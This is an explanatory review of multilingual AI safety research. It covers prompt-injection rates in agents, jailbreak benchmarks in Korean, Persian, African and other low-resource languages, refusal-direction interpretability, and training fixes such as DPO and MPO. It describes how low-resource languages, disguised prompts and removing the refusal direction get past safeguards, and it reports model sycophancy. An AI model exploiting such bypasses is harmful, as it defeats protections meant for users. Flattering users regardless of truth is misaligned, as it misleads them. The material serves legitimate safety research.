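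Safety depends on the format of a task as well as its subject. Attackers sometimes hide instructions in the emails or web pages that an agent reads. On a benchmark of such attacks, the chance that an attacker succeeded within 15 attempts fell from 83.2% for Haiku 4.5 to 7.1% for Haiku 5.5. The newer model's rate was 0.2% in coding tasks but 24.4% when it operated a computer through the screen. Without separate figures for Haiku 4.5, it is unclear whether computer use improved less or started from a higher rate.

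### Translating a request or moving it to another country

Most multilingual safety tests translate English prompts. If a request to forge a letter from the US Internal Revenue Service is translated into Korean, it is still about an American agency, and few Koreans would have a use for the letter. Researchers can instead adapt the request to Korea, which they call transcreation. This keeps the harmful intention but replaces the agency with the Korean tax service and changes the other details to ones a Korean user would recognise.

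*ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) used transcreation to separate the effect of language from the effect of local detail. The team came from the Korea AI Safety Institute and Scale AI, which sells training data and model evaluations. Their benchmark has 1,235 harmful tasks about weapons, political violence, crime and leaks of sensitive information. Of these, 670 mention particular institutions, people or places, and each exists in four versions that combine English or Korean with American or Korean details. The other 565 have no local details and exist only in English and in Korean translation. Native Korean speakers did the translation and rewriting without AI tools.

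The score depends on how dangerous an answer is. Each task has up to seven yes-or-no questions about the harmful content of the answer, weighted from 1 to 3 by severity. A safe refusal scores 0. Otherwise, the score is the combined weight of the questions answered yes, divided by the total weight of all the questions. For example, if a task had three questions with weights 1, 2 and 3, and only the first two were answered yes, the answer would score 3/6, or 50 on a scale of 0 to 100. The model's score is the average over all tasks.

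The models included GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, two Claude 4.5 models and several Korean ones. Lee and colleagues found consistently less harmful content in the Korean versions. They had expected Korean details to make the models less safe by getting past safeguards built around Western examples. In some models, these details did reduce the Korean versions' advantage.

An invented example shows why a researcher needs all four versions. Suppose a model's harm score, where lower is better, is 40 in English with American details, 30 in Korean with American details, 38 in English with Korean details and 35 in Korean with Korean details. A translated test would show a 10-point improvement in Korean, but the fully Korean version, which is closest to what a Korean user would write, is only 5 points better than the original. Switching to Korean details lowers the score by 2 points in English and raises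 it by 5 in Korean, which averages to a rise of only 1.5 points.

Part of the Korean advantage comes from the prompts. Many of them hide the harmful request in a story or other disguise, and most of the tasks came from an earlier English benchmark. When the researchers removed the disguises, a small advantage remained in closed models such as GPT-5.2. In open models the advantage reversed, and those models were less safe in Korean when asked directly. The disguises may work better in the language they were written for.

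Lee and colleagues also discuss two other Korean studies in which local detail had the opposite effect. CAGE found that prompts adapted to Korea produced more harmful answers than direct translations. KSAFE-MM, which also uses images, found that culturally specific inputs were more successful than generic ones at eliciting harmful answers. A language model generated CAGE's prompts, which covered broader types of harm, while KSAFE-MM included new requests about sensitive Korean history and social issues. Replacing the names in an American scenario may therefore miss the local harms that models handle worst.

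ROK-FORTRESS compares different models from roughly the same period, so it doesn't show whether newer models have improved less on Korean forms of harm. Running its four versions on successive GPT or Claude models would show this.

### Harms with no English original

Some harms have no English equivalent. One example is a derogatory Persian word meaning roughly "Jewlike", which is common in everyday speech. It appears in a study by the Anti-Defamation League, an American advocacy group that campaigns against antisemitism. Israel National News' *AI chatbots consistently fail to identify, reject antisemitism in Persian* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the League collected 800 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok to eight prompts about antisemitism and the Iran war, asked in English and Persian.

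All four chatbots rejected antisemitic claims more effectively in English than in Persian. When the League asked whether US behaviour towards Iran had been "Jewlike", the Persian answers treated this as an ordinary political question and rarely mentioned antisemitism. Nearly all of Gemini's English answers acknowledged that Iran spreads antisemitism, but its Persian answers rarely did.

Eight prompts are a small sample of what people might ask, however many times the researchers repeat them. The League also campaigns on this subject, and it chose the prompts and judged the answers, so native speakers from outside the organisation should check its judgments.

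Some of the differences may also have little to do with safety training. ChatGPT gave nearly 300 links in English and none in Persian, while Gemini named the war in English but described a hypothetical future conflict in Persian. The chatbots may have searched the web less often in Persian. If so, better search could fix part of the problem without new safety training.

This was a single round of testing, so it can't show whether the Persian answers were getting better or worse.

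Larger sets of locally written prompts are starting to appear. In *AlbanianLLMSafety*, Zaghouani, Aldous and Fejzullaj (2026) present 2,951 short prompts written directly in Albanian, on subjects from self-harm to dangerous health advice, but they have not yet tested any models on them. Comparisons with English would need care because the English versions are uncorrected Google translations, and any errors in them would make the English results less reliable. In most comparisons, the non-English prompts are the translated ones.

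### How refusals can still move together

The uneven results by subject are compatible with the Stanford study by Zhang and colleagues, which found that models that refuse one type of harmful request more often tend to refuse other types more often too. This is because that study compares many models that differ widely in safety, while an upgrade usually involves two models with similar overall scores.

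Suppose ten models range from 50% to 99% safe overall, and each model's score on drugs is within 10 points of its overall score. The two scores will be strongly correlated across the ten models, since a model that is unsafe in general will usually be unsafe about drugs too. But a new version of one model could raise its overall score from 98% to 98.5% while its score on drugs falls from 97% to 90%. The share of harmful answers about drugs would more than triple, from 3% to 10%, and the correlation across the ten models would barely change.

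A correlation also covers only the subjects in the test. Before Anthropic added its drug category, an analysis of its results could have found that scores for all the tested types of harm rose and fell together, and still missed drugs, the category on which Mythos Preview did worst.

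## Why would safety depend on the amount of pretraining text?

Some models refuse far fewer harmful requests in languages with little text online. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) tested three small open models from 2024 on the same requests in 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of the harmful requests in high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource languages. This pattern is common but not universal, and some models are least safe in English.

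There are at least five possible explanations, and they predict different results if, for example, a developer trains a new version of a model on much more Swahili text but adds no safety training in Swahili.

| Explanation | What one would expect to see | Effect of more Swahili text alone |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training covers fewer languages than pretraining | Fluent, useful answers to harmful requests | The safety gap may widen |
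| The model understands the requests poorly | Wrong or vague summaries of the requests it fails to refuse | The gap narrows |
| The language only weakly activates the features that trigger refusal | The model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones but still answers them | The gap narrows if the signal gets stronger |
| The model is worse at everything in that language | Similar losses on safety and on unrelated tasks | The gap narrows |
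| The model breaks the language into small, less meaningful pieces | Worse results than in other languages with the same amount of text | Little change unless the developer also changes how the model splits text |

Several of these explanations could be true at once. For example, badly split text could cause poor understanding, which could then weaken the signal to refuse.

### When ability reaches further than safety training

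Pretraining uses more text, and more varied text, than safety training, so a model picks up abilities that its safety training never covered. *Jailbroken* (Wei et al., 2023) calls this mismatched generalisation. A model might learn Swahili from many web pages but learn to refuse from examples that are almost all in English. If the refusals don't carry over, the model will answer harmful requests in Swahili.

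If this hypothesis is right, the greatest danger should lie in languages with a moderate amount of pretraining text, which the model writes well but its safety training neglected. A model gives little usable help in a language it barely knows, so safety need not fall steadily as text gets scarcer.

Safety probably depends on the amount of pretraining text because safety data tends to exist for the same languages as web text. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), the safety filter PolyGuard covers 17 languages and Qwen3Guard covers 119, but much of the multilingual data used to train such filters is machine-translated from English. A filter that officially covers a language may therefore have learned from poor translations.

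### Can the model understand the request?

*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) tested whether models understood translated harmful requests by asking for a one-sentence English summary of each. Open models with 27 to 31 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) recovered the meaning of 60.1% to 92.9% of requests in lower-resource languages. Misunderstanding could therefore affect about 7% to 40% of these requests.

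Closed models understood these requests well but still let more of the harmful ones through to an external tool, so poor understanding can't be the main reason for their failures. When the researchers also translated the system prompt and the tool descriptions, the closed models let through more harmful requests in every language. English instructions may help trigger habits the model learned in English, which would fit mismatched generalisation.

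Smaller models understand much less. Aziz, Hanif and Koto also gave their three models a multiple-choice exam in Swahili, Amharic, Sinhala and Yoruba. Guessing would score about 25%, and the models scored between 23.0% and 34.5%.

However, a better exam score did not mean more refusals. In Swahili, Llama-3.1-8B scored 34.5% on the exam and refused 38.6% of harmful requests, while Gemma-2-9B scored 28.9% but refused 86.2%. In Amharic, Llama again had the higher exam score but refused 9.8% of harmful requests, while Gemma refused 72.7%. Recognising harm probably takes less understanding than answering an exam question, since a few words about weapons or drugs may be enough.

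### What is a refusal direction?

A model could also detect that a request is harmful and still fail to refuse it. To look for this, researchers examine the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer uses to represent the text of a prompt. They average the activations for many harmful prompts, then subtract the average for many harmless ones. The result is like an arrow pointing from the harmless prompts towards the harmful ones.

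This arrow is called the refusal direction because it affects whether the model refuses. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that removing the direction from chat models' activations mostly stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If the average is (4, 3) for harmful prompts and (1, −1) for harmless ones, the difference is (3, 4), which has length 5. Dividing by that length gives (0.6, 0.8). A prompt's score is 0.6 times its first number plus 0.8 times its second, so the average harmful prompt scores 4.8 and the average harmless one −0.2. A harmful prompt in another language might have activations of (2, 1) and score only 2.0, slightly closer to the harmless average, so the model might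 answer it.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, tested whether languages share a refusal direction. They translated harmful and harmless prompts from English into 13 other languages and found that the languages' directions were roughly parallel. The directions from English, German, Chinese and Thai each controlled refusals in the other languages where the models normally refused.

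Adding the English direction reduced Gemma-2-9B's compliance with harmful requests to zero in most languages, but in Yoruba compliance fell only from 58% to 28%.

Wang and colleagues attribute safety gaps to weaker separation between harmful and harmless prompts outside English. But their measure of separation predicts safety poorly. In Llama-3.1-8B it was higher for Yoruba (0.32) than for German (0.22), yet the model complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. The measure also rises when prompts are tightly grouped, which the researchers think inflated the Yoruba score.

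### Recognising harm without refusing

Aziz and colleagues found that models can often detect harm in languages where they rarely refuse. They built a direction from ten high-resource languages and used it to score prompts in all 23 languages studied. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85% of the time, and even the weakest results were far better than chance.

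But harmful prompts in low-resource languages scored lower overall, so fewer reached the range in which models usually refuse. Adding the direction restored many refusals, and low-resource languages needed more of it. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because changing the signal changed the behaviour.

A weak signal doesn't explain every failure. In one experiment, the researchers added the direction only when a small classifier judged a prompt harmful. The classifier correctly flagged 83.6% of harmful Amharic prompts in Qwen2.5-7B. But 52.1% of all harmful Amharic prompts were flagged, had the direction added, and still got an answer.

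The harmful and harmless prompts also came from different datasets, so the direction may partly reflect subject or style. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) reduced this problem by pairing each malicious prompt with a similar harmless one. The study used Sarvam-30B, a model built for English and Indian languages. In a middle layer, the arrow for English was nearly parallel to those for Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam, with an average cosine similarity of 0.90 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). But the arrows for the Indian languages were only 59% to 67% as long as the English one, so the signal was present but weaker.

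The languages diverged more in later layers. Sarvam-30B is a mixture-of-experts model, so most of its layers contain many small networks, called experts, and use only a few for each token. English shared five to seven of its ten most harm-related experts with each Indian language in the middle layer, but at most two in the last layer. The model may therefore detect harm with shared experts but produce refusals with different ones in each language. If so, safety training in English might not reach the experts that produce refusals in Tamil. Kompella and Mahajan found the same loss of overlap in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which complied with 28% of harmful requests in Indian languages and 7% in English.

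### Is the refusal direction shared or not?

In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) reached a conclusion that seems to contradict that of Wang and colleagues. They built LoDNA, a set of harmful prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected machine translations of English prompts, then wrote a second version of each with more local wording.

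The researchers computed an arrow for each language and measured how much of the English refusal signal it kept:

retained share = (r_en · r_L) / (r_en · r_en)

In this formula, r_en is the English arrow and r_L is the arrow for the other language. The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in two lists and adding the results. The share equals the cosine similarity between the two arrows times the length of r_L relative to r_en. For Swahili in Llama-3.1-8B, the cosine was 0.46 and the Swahili arrow was 0.59 times as long as the English one, so Swahili kept about 27% of the signal.

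That was the highest result among the 12 combinations of three models and four languages. The other 11 all kept less than 10% when the prompts were literal translations. Six were slightly negative, meaning the arrow pointed a little away from the English one. By the same formula, the figures for Sarvam-30B imply that its Indian languages kept between 53% and 60%.

The choice of languages explains the disagreement better than the choice of models. The two studies have only English in common, but both tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, so different models cannot be the main reason. Wang and colleagues claim that languages share the direction if a model already refuses reliably in them, and they warn that this may not extend to languages with extremely little data. The models in LoDNA had no explicit safety training in its four African languages, so low figures for those languages don't contradict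 Wang and colleagues' claim.

*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) found intermediate cases. Qwen2.5-14B complied with 24.7% of harmful requests in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. Adding the English refusal direction cut these rates to about 1%, 41% and 43%. The model therefore still complied with many harmful requests in the two languages where it had been least safe.

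Ivanova concludes that directions taken from Bashkir and Tajik do not reliably affect refusals in any language. That seems too strong for Tajik, because removing its direction raised compliance in Belarusian from 24.7% to 71.9%. The signal can also be strongest in different layers for different languages. The Bashkir direction matched the English one best in layers 35 to 40, well after the layer that worked best for English, while the best match for Tajik came earlier. Oppong and colleagues calculated their retained shares only at layer 16, so they may have missed part of the signal.

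LoDNA's results are harder to reconcile with those of Aziz and colleagues, who tested Amharic and Swahili in two of the same models. A model can retain only a small share of its English signal in another language and still distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones well. Suppose harmful prompts score 10 on average in English and 1 in Swahili, harmless prompts average 0 in both, and the model refuses any prompt that scores above 5. Swahili then retains only 10% of the English signal. If the Swahili scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 0.5, a harmful prompt will still outscore a harmless one 92% of the time, but the model will refuse almost none of the harmful prompts.

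A negative share means that harmful prompts scored lower than harmless ones on average. LoDNA produced negative shares for Amharic in both models and for Swahili in Qwen, but Aziz and colleagues found detection well above chance in all three cases. For Qwen, the two teams measured neighbouring layers, so the choice of layer is unlikely to explain the disagreement.

The harmless prompts are a more likely cause. Aziz and colleagues translated one set into every language, while Oppong and colleagues took theirs from different collections, including a safety dataset for English and a corpus of translated sentences for Twi. Their arrows may therefore mix harmfulness with differences in subject and style that vary by language. This also makes it hard to interpret their finding that literal and localised prompts gave almost identical arrows. Some of that similarity is automatic, because they subtracted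 the same harmless average from both.

Oppong and colleagues argue that models understand these requests but do not connect them to refusal. But the native speakers who checked the answers rated Mistral's understanding as weak in all four languages. Together, the studies suggest that the refusal direction is partly shared and is weaker in languages where models have had little training. The figure of under 10% is too uncertain to measure how much safety carries over.

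### The same penalty on harmless topics

If only safety training fails to carry over, performance should drop much less on subjects unrelated to safety. In *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested this with sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right. They gave six open models opinionated messages on 33 topics in 38 languages. Each message came with two fixed replies, one agreeing and one declining or disagreeing, and they recorded which reply the model gave a higher probability. Since the models did not write their own replies, garbled writing could not affect the result.

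The table compares 19 high-resource languages with five that are almost absent from the data used to train models to follow instructions: Assamese, Burmese, Khmer, Lao and Odia. The first two columns show how often each model preferred the agreeing reply. The last two show how many percentage points higher that rate was in the five languages than in the 19, for neutral topics such as diet and entertainment and for dangerous ones such as illegal activities and drug use.

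| Model | High-resource languages | Five rare languages | Gap on neutral topics | Gap on dangerous topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 35.2% | 10.2 | 12.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 45.2% | 18.2 | 19.8 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 55.3% | 17.9 | 14.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 57.2% | 29.0 | 28.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 39.2% | 12.7 | 13.7 |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 56.8% | 34.6 | 40.9 |

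For Qwen, the penalty was 18.2 points on neutral topics and 19.8 on dangerous ones. A failure specific to safety should have produced a large penalty on dangerous topics and a small one on neutral topics. The two penalties were nearly equal, as one would expect if the model is simply worse at handling those languages.

The overall rates also suggest that the models understood less in the rare languages. A model that understood nothing and chose at random would agree 50% of the time, and most of the models moved towards that figure in those languages. But several models agreed with dangerous messages more than 70% of the time in languages such as Khmer and Lao, which random choice alone doesn't explain. In the published examples, the agreeing replies repeat more of the user's wording, which may lead a model that doesn't understand the message to assign them a higher probability.

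A broader failure of training could produce the same pattern. Developers can also train models not to flatter users, and if none of that later training carried over, models would do worse on both neutral and dangerous topics. The study is therefore better evidence against a problem confined to safety than against mismatched generalisation in general.

The gaps may also be less equal in relative terms. If the models agreed with dangerous messages less often to begin with, the same rise in percentage points would be a larger proportional increase.

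Some requests are unusually hard in particular languages, and a general deficit doesn't explain this either. In the Stanford study, Zhang and colleagues repeated the test and found that this extra difficulty was stable, with a correlation of 0.89 between runs. A model that was equally worse at everything in Swahili would not show this pattern.

### Words in fragments

A program called a tokeniser splits text into pieces called tokens before a model processes it. Developers usually build the tokeniser from a sample of text, so common words in widely written languages often become single tokens. Words in rarer languages tend to be split into many tokens, and in some scripts even a single letter can take several. A model may find it harder to connect these tokens with the dangerous ideas it learned to refuse in English.

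Shah and colleagues measured fertility, the average number of tokens per word. A ten-word sentence that becomes 13 tokens has a fertility of 1.3. Mistral and Qwen were much more sycophantic in languages with higher fertility. Sarvam-M, whose tokeniser suits Indian scripts, agreed with users about as often in 14 low-resource languages (19.5%), most of them South Asian, as in high-resource ones (20.5%).

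Shah and colleagues call this causal evidence, but Sarvam-M also had more training in Indian languages, which could explain the result without the tokeniser. The measure of fertility treats the text between two spaces as a word, but Khmer, Lao and Burmese are not normally written with spaces between words, so their fertility looks much higher than it is. These are three of the five rare languages, so they could account for much of the correlation.

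Adding script and language family to resource level improved the researchers' predictions. For Qwen, the share of variation between languages that they could explain rose from 61% to 79%. But the 38 languages belong to ten families and use 18 scripts, 13 of which are used by only one language in the sample. With so many categories and so few languages, some improvement would occur even if script and family had no effect.

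The problem is severe in Amharic, where Oppong and colleagues found that Qwen's answers contained corrupted script and Mistral produced strings that were not Amharic words. They warn that badly split text may also have distorted their measurements of the refusal signal. But languages with their own scripts do not always have the lowest refusal rates. Llama-3.1-8B refused 20.8% of harmful requests in Yoruba, which uses the Latin alphabet, and 40% to 45% in Khmer, Burmese and Sinhala.

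### What web share leaves out

Aziz and colleagues call a language's share of Common Crawl a coarse proxy for undisclosed training data, and their results include clear exceptions. Llama-3.1-8B refused 57.0% of harmful requests in Japanese, a high-resource language, but 75.2% in Greek and 76.6% in Hebrew, which are medium-resource.

A language can also benefit from a related language that has more text. Belarusian is close to Russian, so a model may apply some of what it learned from Russian text. This could help explain why Qwen2.5-14B was much safer in Belarusian than in Tajik or Bashkir. A language's own share of the web does not reflect this benefit. The number of speakers is no better a guide. Ivanova points out that Yoruba has about 47 million native speakers but few language-processing tools.

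Translation quality tends to be lower for languages with a smaller share of web text, but it cannot explain all the differences in safety. Aziz and colleagues translated their prompts back into English and scored how closely they matched the originals. The harmful prompts scored slightly higher in Sinhala than in Polish (94.5 against 93.7 out of 100), yet Qwen refused 41.4% of them in Sinhala and 87.6% in Polish. Translation may still have some effect, because such scores can miss unnatural wording.

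Safety data is the hardest factor to separate from web share, because a language with plenty of text is also more likely to have good translation software, native-speaking annotators and examples of refusals. Comparing languages therefore cannot show which of these matters most. A better test would change the safety training in one language and leave everything else the same.

The studies of activations also cover only open models, most of them small. Lee and colleagues repeated the MultiJail test on 13 models from 2025 and 2026 and found that the gap between low- and high-resource languages had largely disappeared for the most advanced ones, falling to 0.04 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5. More text, better tokenisers and wider safety training could all have contributed, but outside researchers cannot examine the activations of closed models to find out.

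## Does safety training in the weaker language close the gap?

Safety training can close much of the gap in some weaker languages, but the result depends heavily on the method. In an early experiment, translated safety examples helped far less in languages with little available text. Later experiments cut unsafe answers in Swahili by more than two thirds, in one case without any Swahili examples.

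Most of these experiments change the safety training but not the pretraining, so they can help show which of the two causes a language's safety gap. If adding safety examples in Swahili closes the Swahili gap, the main problem was probably missing safety data. If it doesn't, the model may have seen too little Swahili in pretraining to learn from the examples. But the examples could also be badly translated, or the training method could be poor.

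### An early experiment that blamed pretraining

Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*, trained Llama 2 7B, an open model with no previous safety training, on the same safety examples in ten languages. Five were high-resource (English, Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French) and five were low-resource (Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Urdu and Halh Mongolian). The researchers machine-translated the examples from English.

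The researchers began with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate good answers. They then added reinforcement learning, which encourages answers that a second program, the reward model, scores highly. The table shows the percentage of relevant replies that were harmful, and includes Meta's own chat version of Llama 2 for comparison.

| Model | High-resource | Low-resource | Gap |
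|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 77.4 | 80.4 | 3.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 57.4 | 70.6 | 13.2 |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 66.0 | 78.0 | 12.0 |
| Meta's chat version | 35.6 | 57.0 | 21.4 |

Fine-tuning lowered the rate of harmful responses by 20.0 percentage points in high-resource languages and 9.8 in low-resource ones. (The paper gives the first figure as 23.0, apparently because it subtracts from the starting rate for low-resource languages.) The gap was small before safety training and grew because high-resource languages improved more. Training on one low-resource language at a time did not help, even in that language.

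Reinforcement learning made things worse, probably because the reward model was poor. Given two answers, it picked the better one 63.3% of the time in high-resource languages and 49.4% in low-resource ones, which is no better than chance.

Shen and colleagues attributed the problem to scarce pretraining text, but their most direct test is weak evidence for this. They applied the same fine-tuning to ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with extra multilingual pretraining. In both groups of languages, ALMA's harmful rate was 2.4 points lower than ordinary Llama 2's, so the gap stayed at 13.2 points. If scarce text caused the gap, the extra pretraining should have helped the low-resource languages more.

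The harmful rate also excludes irrelevant replies. After fine-tuning, only 37.8% of replies in high-resource languages and 28.2% in low-resource ones were relevant. Multiplying the average harmful rate by the average share of relevant replies gives a rough estimate of how many of all replies were harmful. In low-resource languages, this was about 20% both before and after fine-tuning, while in high-resource languages it fell from about 26% to 22%. By this measure, the training did not make the model safer in low-resource languages, but it was no less safe in them than in high-resource ones.

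### The same number of examples in different languages

A later experiment varied the languages in the training data. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) started with two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, from which other developers had removed the refusal direction. They retrained both models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), using pairs of answers to the same request, one a refusal and the other harmful. The training made the refusal more likely relative to the harmful answer.

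The table gives average unsafe response rates (%) for six Germanic and Romance languages (including English) and for six Slavic and Baltic languages. The paper calls the second group low-resource, although Polish and Czech are high-resource by their share of Common Crawl.

| Training data | Examples | 8B, Germanic and Romance | 8B, Slavic and Baltic | 70B, Germanic and Romance | 70B, Slavic and Baltic |
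|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.8 | 59.0 | 67.2 | 68.7 |
| English only | 2,889 | 1.8 | 3.3 | 1.2 | 9.1 |
| Six Germanic and Romance languages | 17,334 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 0.6 | 5.2 |
| All 12 languages | 34,668 | 1.1 | 6.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

In the larger model, safety training examples in the weaker languages almost closed the gap. Slovenian had an unsafe response rate of 19.8% after English-only training and 1.5% after training in all 12 languages. The 12-language set was also much bigger, but size alone probably doesn't explain the result. Increasing the data sixfold without adding any Slavic or Baltic languages only lowered the average unsafe response rate in those languages from 9.1% to 5.2%.

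In the smaller model, training on English examples alone improved safety in the Slavic and Baltic languages more than training on the full set did. But after English-only training, the model often stopped replying in the user's language. The share of replies in the right language fell by nearly 40% in Czech, Slovak and Slovenian.

The researchers also trained the smaller model on one language at a time, with the same number of examples in each. After training on Latvian examples, 8.1% of the model's responses in Latvian were unsafe, compared with 6.2% after training on English examples. English examples also worked better for Lithuanian, but local examples worked better for Czech and Slovenian. This fits the idea that training examples are less effective in a language the model handles poorly, since Latvian and Lithuanian are among the least represented of the 12 languages.

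However, both models had been through safety training before other developers removed their refusals. Retraining may have partly restored that earlier behavior, which would make English examples look more effective than they would be in a model that had never learned to refuse.

### Real examples of Singlish

Safety data can make a large difference when the model already knows the language. *Safe at the Margins* (Lim, Khoo et al., 2025) used SEA-Lion, a version of Llama 3 8B adapted to Southeast Asian languages but without explicit safety training. The 25,000 training examples were built from posts on Singaporean internet forums, so the Singlish was real, not machine-translated. Half the prompts were harmful.

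Supervised fine-tuning reduced the rate of toxic replies to harmful prompts from 50.5% to 9.8%. A second stage, Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), reduced it to 8.7%. KTO uses single answers labelled good or bad, so it doesn't need pairs of answers to compare.

The total reduction in toxicity is 83%, below the paper's advertised 99%. The 99% figure seems to come from the refusal rate, which rose from 9.3% to 99.6%. If the toxicity and refusal rates are both right, at least 8.3% of the replies were refusals that the toxicity filter still flagged, so the filter may overstate the remaining toxicity.

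Missing safety data was probably the main problem for Singlish. But Singlish shares much of its vocabulary with English, so the result is weak evidence about Igbo or Kamba. It also doesn't show how much of the safety gap closed, because the researchers had no matched test in standard English. On a different test, which used English statements about minority groups, toxic replies fell from 19.5% to 5.9%.

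### Copying the English preference

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, noticed that models strongly prefer safe answers to unsafe ones in English but barely do so in Swahili or Bengali. Their method, multilingual reward gap optimisation (MPO), tries to copy the strength of the English preference into other languages. For Swahili it works as follows:

1. Take a harmful request in English with one safe and one unsafe answer, and translate all three into Swahili.
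2. Use the original model to calculate how likely each English answer is. This is the average log-probability per token, so a long answer isn't penalised for its length. The safe answer's average minus the unsafe answer's is the reward gap.
3. Calculate the reward gap for the Swahili answers in the model being trained.
4. Adjust the model to bring the Swahili gap closer to the English one, while penalising changes to how it represents the English request.

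The quantity that training tries to reduce is

(β × gap in Swahili − gap in English)² + change in the English representation

where β is a scaling constant. Suppose the English averages are −1.0 for the safe answer and −2.5 for the unsafe one, a gap of 1.5. Each token of the safe answer is then about 4.5 times as likely, on average, as each token of the unsafe one. If the Swahili averages are −2.0 and −2.1, the gap is 0.1 and the ratio is only about 1.1. With β set to 1, the first term is (0.1 − 1.5)², or 1.96. If training raises the Swahili gap to 1.3, the term falls to 0.04.

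The researchers used 100 English examples and translated them into six languages with Google Translate. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on the same 700 pairs with several methods, then tested it on MultiJail. The table shows some of the unsafe response rates (%).

| Training | English | Korean | Bengali | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 14.6 | 52.4 | 49.5 | 37.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12.7 | 31.4 | 31.8 | 39.4 |
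| DPO | 6.4 | 15.9 | 22.9 | 37.1 |
| MPO | 2.2 | 4.8 | 12.4 | 10.8 |

Fine-tuning and DPO did almost nothing for Swahili, but MPO cut the rate by 71% with the same model and the same translations. So if ordinary safety training fails in a language, that does not prove the model saw too little of that language in pretraining. This weakens the conclusion that Shen and colleagues drew from their experiment.

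MPO reduced the gap between Swahili and English from 23 percentage points to 9, but the ratio of the two rates rose from 2.6 to 4.9 because the English rate fell by a larger proportion. The gains were smaller in Gemma-2-9B, where the Bengali rate fell only from 20.3% to 16.5%. The test counted only meaningful refusals as safe, so part of the improvement may come from clear refusals replacing irrelevant replies.

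Using the English preference as the target seems to matter. When Zhao and colleagues used the Swahili preference instead, Llama's average unsafe response rate across the six test languages rose from 31.9% to 44.5%.

### Training the parts that languages share

A model might not need Swahili safety examples if training could target the parts of the network that handle meaning in every language. In *LASA*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for the layer where translations of the same request had the most similar activations. They trained a small classifier on that layer to recognise harmful requests, then trained the model to use the classifier's output when answering.

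The new method's safety data was all in English, Chinese and Korean. On MultiJail, the method cut the unsafe response rate in Swahili from 46% to 8% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 56% to 13% in Qwen2.5-7B. MPO, with training data in the same three languages, only cut the rates to 28% and 46%, so MPO seems to work much better when its data includes the target language. On a second set of translated requests, the unsafe response rates in Swahili after training with the new method were 16% for Llama and 25% for Qwen.

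These models could evidently recognise many harmful requests in Swahili, but ordinary training had not connected that ability to refusal. Pretraining still limited the classifier's accuracy. Among the Qwen2.5 models, the classifier was more accurate in Swahili when the model scored higher on a Swahili general knowledge exam, although the benefit levelled off at higher scores.

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Transfers Safety?*, targeted even smaller parts of the network. They identified neurons that were important for refusing harmful requests but not for ordinary tasks, then found which of these English shared with each of several other languages. In Qwen3-8B, switching off the shared neurons raised the unsafe response rate in the other languages from 22.1% to 34.0%. Switching off the same number of random neurons raised it only to 23.1%.

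The researchers conclude that weaker languages rely strictly on the neurons they share with English. That conclusion is too strong, especially for Llama-3.1-8B, where switching off the shared neurons raised the rate only from 35.1% to 40.7%. Switching off each language's full set of safety neurons raised Llama's average from 31.5% to 67.5%, so other neurons must matter too. The researchers also retrained only the English safety neurons on translated examples, changing less than 0.6% of the model's parameters. They report that this improved safety in the weaker languages more than existing methods did.

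### When a safer model is a bad teacher

More safety data can also make a model less safe. In distillation, a smaller model (the student) learns from the answers of a stronger one (the teacher). In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected answers from OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages and trained three open models on them. The teacher's unsafe response rate on MultiJail was 3.1%, lower than any student's.

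| Student | Before (%) | All teacher answers (%) | Simple refusals only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5 | 13.9 | 5.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0 | 21.6 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7 | 8.3 | 4.0 |

The gap between high- and low-resource languages roughly doubled in Gemma and Qwen and barely changed in Llama. The increases in Gemma and Qwen appeared again when the researchers repeated the training, but Llama's was small enough to be due to chance.

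The researchers suspected that the teacher's more nuanced answers, such as careful discussions of controversial history or unsafe role-play, had made the students less safe. These answers made up about a third of the data. Training only on simple refusals made Llama and Qwen safer than they were originally, but Gemma was still less safe than before. The students may have copied the teacher's tendency to engage with sensitive subjects without learning when it refused.

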